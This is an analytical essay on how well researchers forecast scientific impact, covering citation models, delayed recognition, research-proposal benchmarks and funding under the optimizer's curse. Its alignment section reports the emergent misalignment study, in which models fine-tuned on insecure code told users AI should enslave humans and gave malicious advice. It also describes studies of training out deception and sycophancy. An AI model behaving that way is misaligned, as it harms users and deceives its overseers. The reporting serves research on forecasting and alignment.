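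Influence is probably hard to predict because a few years of data can fit very different futures. If a paper's citations are still rising after five years, one curve that fits the record may level off at 50 and another at many thousands. *Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014), written by the creators of a citation model, attributes the model's errors to this overfitting and says that standard methods for restraining the parameters would prevent it. It also reports that the model beat the simple alternative even without this correction.

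A later test partly supports both sides. *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited* (Reia and Fontanari, 2021) followed 4,669 physics papers from the 1960s for 50 years and fitted the model to the first ten years. It sorted the papers into four classes by how early or late their citations arrived. For the 36% of papers whose citations came earliest, the best forecast was that they would gain no more. The model gave the best forecasts for the other three classes, but its average error was still about 40% for the class with the latest citations, which contained 8% of the papers.

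About 60% of the papers in that small class were among the most cited tenth, and they made up nearly half of that tenth. Yet after two years, they had no more citations than the other papers. Part of this pattern follows from how the papers were sorted. If two papers each have ten citations after two years, and those are half of one paper's eventual total but only 7% of the other's, the totals must be 20 and 143. The classes were also visible only in hindsight, so an evaluator looking at two-year counts could not have known which class a paper belonged to.

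Early citations rank papers fairly well overall but are much less reliable for picking out the few that matter most. Across all papers published in 1980, the rank correlation between early citations and citations after 31 years was 0.27 in the first year and 0.76 by the third, according to an analysis that Stegehuis and colleagues cite. Reia and Fontanari go too far in concluding that early citations are essentially worthless for evaluation. They kept only papers with at least ten citations in their first five years, about a fifth of those published, and restricting the range this way weakens correlations.

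### When a scientist's top paper appears

If influence depended mainly on skills that researchers improve with practice, their most influential papers would tend to come late. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, using 2,887 physicists with careers of at least 20 years. For each physicist, they found the paper with the most citations ten years after publication and noted where it came in the sequence of that person's papers.

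A scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence of their publications. If someone publishes 50 papers, the first and the last each have a 2% chance of being the most cited. Scientists publish their most-cited paper more often in their first 20 years than later, but this reflects how many papers they publish at each stage. When Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each scientist's papers, the timing looked the same. The position of the most-cited paper was also random in six other disciplines.

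Scientists nevertheless differ in how well their papers do. Sinatra and colleagues describe a paper's citations as

$$c_{10} = Q_i\,p,$$

where $Q_i$ is a stable factor for each scientist and $p$ varies from paper to paper. When they worked with logarithms, which reduce the effect of extreme counts, they estimated a variance of 0.21 for $Q$ and 0.93 for $p$. The scientist's factor therefore accounts for about 18% of the variation in the logarithm of citations. A funder who knew every applicant's $Q$ exactly, but nothing about the individual papers, could make forecasts that correlated at about 0.43 with this outcome.

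Sinatra and colleagues call $p$ luck, but it includes everything that differs between two papers by the same person, and the author may be able to see some of those differences. The random timing of top papers shows only that career stage is a poor guide to which papers will do best. The ICML rankings suggest that authors can sometimes recognise their best work.

Later studies have found exceptions to the rule. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024), it held for scientists in general but not for a sample of university faculty on the tenure track. *Mid-career pitfall of consecutive success in science* (2024) confirms that a scientist's most cited papers tend to cluster in "hot streaks", so a recent success helps somewhat in predicting how the next few papers will do. *Quantifying the dynamics of peak innovation in scientific careers* (2023) found that the timing of a scientist's most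 innovative paper is not entirely random either. It measured innovation by whether later work cites a paper more than it cites the paper's own references.

### Citations to old papers and new ones

Forecasts of a scientist's future citations can look impressive because most of those citations may go to papers that already exist. Mazloumian (2012), in *Predicting Scholars' Scientific Impact*, used the careers of about 150,000 scientists to predict citations to existing and future papers separately. For papers already published, he could explain 80% of the variation in the next year's citations ($r^2 = 0.80$). The best single predictor was the scientist's current number of citations per year. Citations to papers not yet published were hardly predictable, even when he combined ten measures of past performance.

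If a scientist's papers received 500 citations this year, they will probably receive a similar number next year, because other researchers already know and use them. But that count is of little use for predicting whether the scientist's next project will attract 5 citations or 500, which is usually what a hiring committee or funder wants to know.

Career measures that can only rise can make forecasts seem better than they are. One is the h-index, the largest number $h$ such that a scientist has $h$ papers with at least $h$ citations each. A forecaster who knows that somebody's h-index is 30 already knows that it will be at least 30 in five years. Penner, Pan and colleagues (2013), in *On the predictability of future impact in science*, examined 762 careers and found that this built-in continuity made a popular forecasting model look much more accurate than it was. The model's forecasts were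 least accurate for young researchers, for whom employers need them most.

Sinatra and colleagues also forecast scientists' h-indexes, using $Q$ estimated from each scientist's first 20 papers. After 40 papers, 71% of the scientists had an h-index within two standard deviations of the forecast. The share would have been about 95% if the errors had followed a bell curve and the model's standard deviations had been accurate.

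Mazloumian's result is also limited because he used only citation and publication statistics, and did not test whether someone who read a research plan could do better. More information is available once a paper exists. *Predicting the Importance of Current Papers* (Boyack and Klavans, 2005) considered the standing of each new paper's journal, references and authors. The journal was the best predictor, explaining 22.3% of the variation in importance out of a potential 29.1%, which still left most of the variation unexplained.

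### Delayed recognition

Some papers attract almost no attention for decades before other researchers take them up. One example is a 1980 paper about this phenomenon by Eugene Garfield, the founder of the Science Citation Index. Mir and Ausloos (2025) combined several databases to reconstruct its citation history in *Forsaking your own*. The paper received 10 citations in its first 25 years, excluding Garfield's own, and then 20 between 2007 and 2010. Annual citations peaked at 19 in 2018.

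A 2004 paper by Anthony van Raan revived interest in such works and renamed them "sleeping beauties". It did not cite Garfield's paper. By that year, Garfield had become sceptical. He and Wolfgang Glänzel analysed about half a million papers from 1980 and concluded that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years.

How common delayed recognition seems depends on the definition. Garfield's paper meets van Raan's original criteria but fails Garfield's own, which count self-citations and require a tenfold increase in citations by the age of 20. Ke and colleagues avoided fixed thresholds by drawing a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its highest annual count. If $\ell_t$ is the height of the line in year $t$, $c_t$ is the actual number of citations that year and $t_m$ is the peak year, their "beauty coefficient" is

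$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{t_m}\frac{\ell_t-c_t}{\max(1,c_t)}.$$

A paper whose annual citations rise steadily scores 0. One with no citations for ten years and then 20 in the next year scores 90. A physics paper from 1951 that had few citations until 1994 scores 1,722.

Ke and colleagues calculated this score for 22 million papers. Most scored low, but there was no gap between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties, and high scores were far more common than a simple model of cumulative advantage would produce. They conclude that delayed recognition is not exceptional. This is compatible with Glänzel and Garfield's finding if long delays are rare but still numerous among millions of papers. Any one neglected paper is still unlikely to be recognized later. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) reports that the probability of an awakening falls rapidly as a deep sleep lengthens.

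Many of these revivals depend on events outside the paper's field. Ke and colleagues found that the most extreme sleeping beauties often became important in a different discipline. Wang, Song and Barabási give the example of Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi's work on random networks, whose citations surged four decades later when network science emerged. To predict that surge, a reader in 1960 would have had to foresee a new field as well as understand the mathematics.

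### How far chance excuses forecasters

If cumulative advantage magnifies early accidents and a paper's importance can depend on discoveries decades away, even excellent judges will often rank papers in the wrong order. Chance could therefore explain why researchers struggle to tell which papers will be influential. It is unclear how much of the difficulty is due to chance, because there is no equivalent of the two NeurIPS committees for citations. When an author fails to pick out a future hit, the cause could be chance or something a better judge would have noticed.

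Chance does not explain why forecasts are too high on average, just as noisy reviewing did not explain the NeurIPS authors' optimism. A forecaster can look up what share of past papers became hits. Of the ICML papers, 1.4% gained more than 150 citations. A forecaster who gave each paper a 10% chance would have expected about 153 to gain that many, but only 22 did.

Investigators' forecasts for their clinical trials were too optimistic by more than bad luck would typically explain. If the 104 trials with known results had been independent and the forecasts correct, chance would typically have moved the success rate by about 5 percentage points, but the forecasts were 16 points too high. For the 536 forecasts of on-time completion, chance would account for an error of about 2 points, but the actual error was 59 points. An event that affected many trials at once, such as a pandemic, could cause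 a larger error than chance in independent trials, but these data end in June 2019, before the COVID-19 pandemic.

Citation counts are skewed, so a sound forecast can look optimistic. An author who predicts 15 citations for every ICML paper will guess too high for most of them but be almost exactly right about the average. Researchers could test authors for optimism without this ambiguity by asking them for the probability that a paper will pass a given number of citations.

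## How well alignment researchers predict results and judge proposals

Far less direct evidence exists on alignment researchers' predictions than on predictions about conference papers, clinical trials or replications. No study seems to have collected a large set of their forecasts and scored them against outcomes. The evidence consists of a survey about one surprising paper, a trial of 30 researchers' ideas, ten researchers' ratings of proposals that nobody has carried out, and a few forecasts by individuals and funders.

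### A result that surprised researchers

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that they had trained AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then often misbehaved on topics unrelated to code, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans or by giving malicious advice. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

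Before publishing, Evans and his colleagues surveyed researchers who did not know the results. Respondents judged how surprising each result would be on a long list that mixed the actual results with other plausible ones. According to Evans, they found the actual results highly surprising, especially the models' mentions of Hitler and their hostility to humans.

Evans's summary omitted the number of respondents and their average ratings, so we can't calculate a Brier score or an AUC from it. The design could have measured discrimination by comparing ratings of the real and invented results. If respondents found both equally surprising, they couldn't tell which experiments would work. If they found the real results more surprising, they did worse than guessing.

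Even well-calibrated researchers are sometimes surprised by results. If a researcher correctly gives each of 20 results a 5% chance, on average one of them will happen, and it will surprise the researcher. Betley and colleagues also had a reason to run a survey about this result, because it had startled them too. The survey is good evidence that researchers did not foresee emergent misalignment, but it can't show how often alignment research surprises them.

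*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) notes that emergent misalignment was discovered by accident. Betley explained that the team had trained the insecure models for an earlier project on whether models can describe behaviour they have learned. When the researchers asked these models whether they were aligned with human values, the models rated themselves much lower than expected, so the team checked whether they really were misaligned. A funder judging the earlier project's proposal could not have counted this discovery among the project's benefits.

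### Was it obvious all along?

After the paper came out, some people on social media called the result unsurprising. One argued that the researchers had deliberately trained a model to act against human interests, so broader misalignment was a natural consequence. Evans replied by citing the survey. The critic accepted that the respondents had been surprised but disagreed with them.

Another commentator, who posts as Janus, pointed out that far more people call results obvious afterwards than predict them beforehand. This is the best argument for surveys of this kind, because people who know a result easily overestimate how likely they would have thought it, and only an answer recorded in advance can show what they believed.

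The critics may still have been partly right, because a forecast can be right about the kind of effect and wrong about its size. Someone could reasonably have given a 70% chance to "narrow training will have some wider effect" and a 2% chance to "a model trained on insecure code will praise Hitler". Colin Fraser had predicted that tampering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways, but was still surprised by the result. A commentator who posts as Roon expected chatbots' personalities to depend on their training data, but did not expect insecure code alone to change them so much.

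Later research has made the original result look easier to explain in some ways but less general in others. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. If so, a good theory of how models learn might have predicted the effect. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it much more brittle than earlier work implied. A few examples of good behaviour seemed to cure the models almost at once, but this depended largely on the length of the responses in the training data. After the experimenters evened out the lengths, the models could go back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour.

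A forecaster would therefore have needed to know which version of the experiment the forecast would be judged against. Betley and colleagues found that the misalignment disappeared if the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. A sceptic who doubted that narrow training generally makes models malicious would have predicted that result correctly but been wrong about the main experiment.

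### Trying out researchers' ideas

Researchers who choose a method for a problem implicitly predict that it will work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested 30 such choices in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average). Each had written a paper about at least one of ten common failures, such as deception or sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Participants had up to eight hours each to propose a way to train one failure out of a small model. The 30 proposals covered seven of the ten failures.

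Chen and colleagues carried out each idea and measured the result on three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests. For each benchmark $b$, they calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score of 1 the method had closed:

$$\text{closed}(b)=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}.$$

A method that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark, so a method must improve on every benchmark to score above zero. For example, closing 50%, 40% and 30% of the gap on three benchmarks gives a score of 39%, but 50%, 40% and 0% gives zero. A method also scores zero if it clearly damages the model's general abilities.

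For three of the seven failures, none of the researchers' ideas scored above zero. All the researchers had published on at least one of the failures, knew which benchmarks mattered and could use AI assistants to search the literature. But the scoring was so strict that a method could help on most benchmarks and still score zero. The researchers also could not revise an idea after seeing its results, which they would normally do in their work. Chen and colleagues did not ask how likely each idea was to succeed, so some researchers may have known that theirs would probably fail.

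The same project tested whether a researcher's choice of direction helps when the method can be revised. AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 proposed a method, trained a model with it, saw the score and tried again for up to 48 hours. In 30 runs the agents began with one of the human ideas, and in another 30 they chose their own starting point. Both sets reached similar scores.

The agents' best method also beat the best human idea for all seven failures, but this comparison favours the agents. Their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers submitted about four ideas per failure and could not improve them. The comparison between the two sets of runs is fairer. It suggests that choosing the right starting point matters little when each attempt takes half an hour of training and gets a clear score, because an agent could abandon a poor idea after one fair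 try. The initial choice matters much more for a researcher who spends three years on a programme before learning whether it works.

### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Research proposals are harder to evaluate when no benchmark can show whether they worked. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE* (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation), therefore measured how much researchers agree about them. They needed this measurement before they could test whether AI models judge safety research as well as people do.

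Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, the non-profit Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had written for a fellowship programme. Each described a project that one or two people could finish in four months. The team used Claude Opus 4.6 to infer what questions might have motivated these projects, then added some questions of their own and discarded weak ones. This left 45 questions, and they used the same model to write three new proposals for each.

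Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, rated the 135 new proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four of them rated the proposals independently and gave their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Each researcher spent about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion.

Baig and colleagues compared each rater's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in that rater's discussion. The table shows how often raters from different pairs preferred the same proposal when choosing between two written for the same question. Agreement by chance would be 50%.

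| Rater's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion | Comparisons (before, after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% | 123, 114 |
| Medium | 49% | 42% | 171, 174 |
| Strong | 59% | 68% | 76, 65 |
| All | 53% | 49% | 370, 353 |

Overall, the researchers agreed about as often as expected by chance, and discussion did not help. Only the confident judgements after discussion showed clear agreement, and they made up less than a fifth of the comparisons. The rise from 59% to 68% among confident judgements could be due to chance, since the samples were small. But the researchers seem to have had some idea of when to trust their own judgement, since they agreed more often when strongly confident, both before and after discussion.

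The 68% matches the rate at which NeurIPS co-authors agreed about their joint papers. If one option really is better and people's errors are independent, 68% agreement would mean that each person is right 80% of the time, and 53% would mean 62%. But researchers who share a mistaken theory could agree every time and always be wrong.

### Where the 77% comes from

A benchmark needs answers that most experts would accept, so Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher had strong confidence in both ratings after discussion and had rated one proposal at least two points above the other. They allowed pairs written for different questions, which gave them many more pairs to choose from. One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs that met these conditions, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances. This left 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals.

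Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. Often no other researcher had rated both proposals in a pair, so in the 85 pairs where they could, they took one outside researcher's score for each proposal and checked which was higher. Agreement was 83% in the 50 pairs where another researcher had rated both proposals. The first method probably understates agreement a little, because one person's 4 can be another's 3.

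The 77% measures how well researchers agree on easy pairs, not how accurately they choose between proposals in general. Testing a panel on funded grants understates its skill because the grants are too similar to each other. Choosing pairs with a wide gap in ratings has the opposite effect. Among confident judgements on proposals for the same question, requiring a two-point gap raised agreement from 68% to 83%, but left only 19 comparisons. The filter removes close pairs, which are the kind a funder faces when choosing between two proposals that both look good.

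Recordings of the discussions showed why researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal. Another 6% came from confusing text, 5% from uncertainty about how far the proposal had to answer the question, and 9% from one person not knowing about earlier work. More careful reading or a literature search could fix most of these. In 23% of cases, the researchers expected different things of a technique or of future AI systems, and in 21% they gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. (The remaining 19% had other causes.)

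Experiments could settle many disagreements about what a technique will do, but not those about what matters. An overall score from 1 to 5 doesn't show which kind of disagreement a panel has. A panel could therefore ask its members for separate forecasts, such as the chance that a method still works on a larger model, and check them later.

TASTE measures agreement with experts. Nobody carried out the proposals, so it can't show whether the research the experts preferred would have been more useful. Agreement may be a poor guide to usefulness, since reviewers' scores for ideas in Si and colleagues' experiment were nearly unrelated to the scores of the finished papers. TASTE's ten raters also came from only two organisations, and the proposals covered short experimental projects. Experts might agree even less about theoretical work and long programmes.

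### AI models as judges of proposals

Baig and colleagues tested 19 AI models on the 92 pairs. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the experts 60% of the time. The others scored as low as 41%, all within the range that guessing could produce. A model that guessed would score 60% or more about 3% of the time, so with 19 models the top score could be luck. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it used more reasoning effort, and by the same amount when it rated proposals one at a time, which suggests some skill.

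The models were weakest at comparing proposals for the same question. Baig and colleagues told both the human raters and the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models focused on it anyway. Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs from different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as its overall 60%, Fable 5 agreed with them on only about four of the 18 pairs from the same question. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

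Baig and colleagues note that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. A score below 50%, such as the lowest, 41%, could mean that a model consistently picks what the experts reject, in which case reversing its answers would give a useful judge. It could also be noise, because with so few pairs each model's score is uncertain by about ten points in either direction.

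The 60% and 77% figures also come from different conditions. The researchers had discussed the proposals and revised their scores, while each model worked alone. Before discussion, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time across all the proposals for a question. The comparison shows that models do worse than experts who have discussed clear-cut cases, but not that they do worse than an individual researcher reading an ordinary proposal.

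### Tests with other yardsticks

TASTE uses experts' opinions as its standard because nobody knows which proposals would have led to useful results. Other tests of "research taste", meaning good judgement about what to study and how, use later outcomes.

*TastyBench* (Mahajan, Yilin and yix, 2025) ranked 38 papers by the average number of citations they gained per month over their first 15 months. The papers dated from early 2024 and were about improving language models' mathematics, coding and reasoning through reinforcement learning (training by reward). The researchers then showed AI models short descriptions of two papers' methods at a time, without results, and asked which project to pursue. In other versions, they asked outright which paper would gain citations faster.

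Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly, whichever question they were asked, and longer descriptions hardly helped. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could read each paper's introduction and methods, its ranking correlated with the real one at 0.525. But introductions often discuss the results, so this was no longer a prediction made in advance.

No humans took the test, so it can't show whether the models were worse than researchers. The task was also unusually hard. Every paper had at least 20 citations, which excluded the failures that might have been easiest to spot. How quickly a paper is cited may also depend on famous authors or access to computing power, and the descriptions mentioned neither. The papers were about making models more capable, not about alignment, and all three models date from 2025.

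Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from literature available in 2025, then checked how closely the proposals matched papers from 2026 in four research areas. The models matched the papers' broad directions but did far worse on specific approaches. This tests how well a model predicts what a field will do, which is an imperfect measure of the quality of its proposals because a field can neglect good ideas.

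The blog post *can frontier models autocomplete safety research* reports a similar test within single papers. Models received the main finding of each of four alignment papers and had up to 64 attempts to guess the supporting experiments. Together, seven models guessed all eight hidden experiments from one paper but only two of seven from another, a sequel to the emergent misalignment work by many of the same researchers. A guess counted even if the model expected the opposite result, so the test measured whether models could think of the right experiment, not whether they could predict its result. It covered only four papers and had no human participants, so it mostly suggests that alignment papers vary in how predictable their choice of experiments is.

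Models do much better when they can learn from results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI development. Both groups designed experiments, which a separate program ran, and used the results to design the next ones. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the score of the best expert on each task using 2.3 times less computing power (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The models were given the problems, so they did not have to decide which were worth solving.

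Together with the trial of researchers' ideas, this suggests that judging a project before it starts is a different skill from steering it once results arrive. Most of the evidence that people or models perform well is about steering.

### Forecasts about programmes and grants

Alignment researchers often publish plans and look back on them later, but few plans include a date, a probability and an outcome that someone else could check. One exception concerns sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking down a neural network's internal activity into concepts people can interpret. In May 2024, Stephen Casper, a critic of this line of research, published probabilities for ten things that Anthropic's next paper on the subject might achieve. When the paper came out later that month, Casper judged that it had achieved three.

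Everything Casper had given more than a 50% chance happened, and nothing else did, so the forecasts had an AUC of 1. Casper also scored the paper against these expectations. It gained $1-p$ points for each achievement given probability $p$ and lost $p$ points for each one it missed, for a total of −0.74. Since the paper achieved three things, its score was 3 minus the sum of the ten probabilities, so Casper had expected 3.74 achievements. The forecasts were about seven percentage points too high on average, a small error for ten predictions.

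This record is good, but the test was easy. The ten items ranged from things such papers usually do to practical uses nobody had yet shown, so much of their order of likelihood was clear in advance. Casper also judged the outcomes himself, and the forecasts covered one paper due within weeks, not whether the research programme would eventually make AI safer.

OpenAI set a much more ambitious target in July 2023, when it announced a Superalignment team to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. The deadline is seven months away, but even then nobody will be able to score the goal as a forecast, because OpenAI gave it no probability and people could disagree about whether the core problems had been solved.

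Funders have more experience of recording forecasts. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a major funder of AI safety research, asks staff who investigate a grant to estimate the probability of particular outcomes. In 2022 it reported that these forecasts were fairly well calibrated across all the causes it supports. That is a better result than authors or clinical trial leaders achieved, perhaps because grantmakers judge other people's projects and get regular feedback. But the forecasts mostly concern milestones, such as whether a grantee will reach a target within a year, and a grantee can meet every milestone without making AI any safer.

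## Choosing among speculative alignment research programmes

A research programme is speculative if its results will take years, researchers have no agreed way to measure its success, and most of its expected value comes from a small chance of a large success. Training a model to resist a known attack is not very speculative, because researchers can use a benchmark to find out within weeks whether the method works. Developing a mathematical theory of how AI systems form goals is speculative because it might take a decade, experts could disagree about whether it had worked, and a partial theory might be worth very little.

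Funders of speculative alignment research have few records to learn from. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been, but learned little, partly because the forecasts were often too vague to check. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) links to about 800 items and tracks some ideas that failed. But its compilers acknowledge that they mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", so their list probably omits many of the most speculative programmes.

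### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a funder estimates the value of several programmes and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are right on average, the chosen programme will usually be worth less than its estimate, because overestimated programmes are more likely to be chosen. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the optimizer's curse in 2006.

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* uses a simplest example in which three options are all worth exactly zero and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a funder who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets nothing. With 30 options, the average disappointment rises to about 2.

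The disappointment shrinks if the options really differ. The table uses figures from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which corrects an error in their original simulation that made the problem look smaller.

| Real gap between one option and the next | Chance of picking the best of three | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
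| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

With a gap of 1, the funder picks the best option nearly three-quarters of the time but still overestimates its value. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer’s curse*, stresses that the curse is this overestimate and doesn't mean the decision was bad. *Valuing Winners* (2026) likewise treats picking the best option and estimating its value as separate aims that need different corrections.

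The curse can also lead to bad choices if some estimates are much less reliable than others. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated a choice among 30 charities whose real effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for 15 "grounded" charities and 200 for 15 "speculative" ones. The speculative charities were no better on average, but one of them had the highest estimate 93% of the time. Choosing the grounded charity with the highest estimate would have saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the charity with the highest estimate overall.

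A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* worries that the optimizer's curse applies to AI safety, because its value is much more uncertain than, for example, the short-term benefits of giving poor people cash. The same problem could arise within alignment research when a funder compares a project that has a benchmark with a theory that has none.

### Shrinking an estimate towards the base rate

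Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what the funder would have expected before evaluating that option, and to move unreliable estimates further. If $V$ is the estimate and $\mu$ is the average value of comparable options, the corrected estimate is

$$v = \alpha V + (1-\alpha)\mu, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+(\sigma_{\text{error}}/\sigma_{\text{true}})^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{error}}$ is the standard deviation of the errors and $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ is the standard deviation of the options' real values. If the two are equal, the corrected estimate lies halfway between $V$ and $\mu$. The formula assumes that both the errors and the real values follow bell curves.

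In titotal's simulation, $\mu$ is zero and $\alpha$ is 0.8 for grounded charities and 0.2 for speculative ones. A grounded charity with an estimate of 250 lives therefore gets a corrected estimate of 200, while a speculative one would need an estimate of 1,000 to match it. After this correction, the funder picks a grounded charity 90% of the time and chooses correctly between the best-looking grounded charity and the best-looking speculative one 75% of the time.

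The formula does not always discount speculative work so heavily, because $\alpha$ depends on the ratio between the two spreads. If the real effects of the speculative charities had a standard deviation of 400 lives instead of 100, their $\alpha$ would be 0.8 as well. People who favour speculative alignment research often similarly believe that a few programmes are far more valuable than the rest. If they are right, a very high estimate deserves more trust than in a field where all programmes are about equally useful.

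Funders can't easily tell how much of the variation in their estimates reflects real differences between programmes and how much is error. Estimates for different programmes may also share errors, such as a mistaken belief about how future AI systems will work. Shared errors weaken the optimiser's curse, so a funder who ignores them will correct too much. In practice, the adjustment involves a lot of judgement. According to titotal, the charity evaluator GiveWell multiplies the estimated income gains from treating children for intestinal worms by 0.13, because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment.

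### Two programmes and their odds of success

Suppose one team wants to build tests that detect deception by AI models and gives itself a 30% chance of success. Another is working on a theory of how models form goals and gives itself 10%. No base rate exists for alignment programmes, so a funder might adjust both estimates by the average error of researchers in other fields.

A convenient way to do this is to multiply each team's odds by a constant. The odds are $p/(1-p)$, so a 30% chance means odds of 0.43. Leaders of clinical trials gave positive results an average chance of 59.6%, but these happened 43.3% of the time. Their odds should have been 0.76 instead of 1.48, which gives a constant of about 0.52. Multiplying the testing team's odds by this constant lowers them from 0.43 to 0.22, which is an 18% chance.

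Forecasts by NeurIPS 2021 authors need a larger correction. The average forecast gave a paper a 67.7% chance of acceptance, but the conference accepted the paper in only 27% of cases, so the correction is to multiply the forecast odds by about 0.18.

Suppose too that either programme would be worth 12 times its cost if it succeeded. Each programme is then worth funding if its chance of success is above 1 in 12, or 8.3%.

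| Correction | Testing programme | Theory programme | Worth funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 10% | Both |
| Trial leaders' average error | 18% | 5% | Testing only |
| NeurIPS authors' average error | 7% | 2% | Neither |

The testing programme ranks higher in every row, so a funder who has already decided to support one of the two can ignore the correction when choosing between them. But whether either is worth funding depends heavily on which correction is right.

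The example assumes that errors in other fields carry over to alignment, which nobody has tested. It also assumes a constant shift, which the NeurIPS data contradict. Predictions below about 35% were roughly accurate there, and both teams' forecasts are in that range. However, the NeurIPS authors had just read that the conference usually accepted 21% of papers, and alignment researchers can't look up a comparable success rate for their own programmes. The 7% and 2% are therefore better read as a pessimistic scenario than as an estimate.

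The order of the two programmes could also be wrong. If the testing team were as optimistic as the average NeurIPS author and the theory team were accurate, the real chances would be 7% for the tests and 10% for the theory. The order can also change if the programmes differ in value. If the theory would be worth 3.2 times as much as the tests, its expected value is slightly higher at the stated odds (0.32 against 0.30) but slightly lower after the trial leaders' correction (0.17 against 0.18).

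Shrinking the forecasts would have a different effect from shifting them. With a base rate of 5% and an $\alpha$ of 0.2, the 30% forecast becomes 10% and the 10% forecast becomes 6%, which brings the two programmes much closer together. A forecast below 5% would rise. Shifting suits teams that are all optimistic to a similar degree, while shrinking suits teams whose forecasts contain a lot of random error. Choosing properly between these methods requires a record of past forecasts and outcomes, which alignment funders mostly lack.

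### Expected-utility review

A funder also needs to know how much a success would be worth. The economists Chiara Franzoni and Paula Stephan proposed asking grant reviewers to estimate the probability and the value of each outcome separately, then multiplying the two. On an ordinary panel, reviewers who doubt a project's feasibility may also rate it as less important, so the same doubt counts twice.

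Wu and Dworkin developed the idea at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research organisation, in *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding* (2023). Their reviewers score the impact of each milestone from 1 to 10. Each extra point means twice the impact, so a score of 8 counts for eight times as much as a score of 5. They chose this scale because a few research projects have far more influence than the rest.

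If two milestones have values $u_1$ and $u_2$ and probabilities $P_1$ and $P_2$, and their values simply add up, the expected utility is

$$u_1P_1 + u_2P_2.$$

If the second milestone includes the first, $u_2$ already contains the value of $u_1$, and the formula becomes

$$u_1P_1 + (u_2-u_1)P_2.$$

In late 2023, FAS tried this method with Metaculus, a forecasting website. Wu reports in *Predicting Progress* that FAS recruited 20 experts to review one proposal each, from a set of five for large life sciences projects, and received 19 complete reviews. Each proposal had one milestone that its authors were confident of reaching and one that was more ambitious. The experts assumed that each project would receive $50 million over five years. They estimated the chance of reaching each milestone before 2031 and predicted how a panel in 2032 would score its scientific and social impact.

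The last column of the table is calculated from the experts' average scores.

| Proposal | Chance of easier milestone | Chance of ambitious milestone | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 41% | 200 |
| 2 | 88% | 36% | 114 |
| 3 | 68% | 34% | 118 |
| 4 | 72% | 47% | 50 or 76 |
| 5 | 55% | 40% | 61 |

Proposal 4 has two values because it was unclear whether the value of its second milestone included the value of its first. The team planned to build a tool for recording from every neuron of a small worm, then use it to model the worm's nervous system. FAS had assumed that the model's value would include the tool's, but some reviewers scored the model lower than the tool. If the model's value includes the tool's, the proposal scores 50 and comes last. If the two values are added together, it scores 76 and comes fourth, ahead of proposal 5.

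The formula for independent milestones is also wrong in both FAS papers. It subtracts $(u_1+u_2)$ times the chance of reaching both milestones, which leaves out the value of projects that reach both. For proposal 5, this would lower the expected utility from 61 to about 34.

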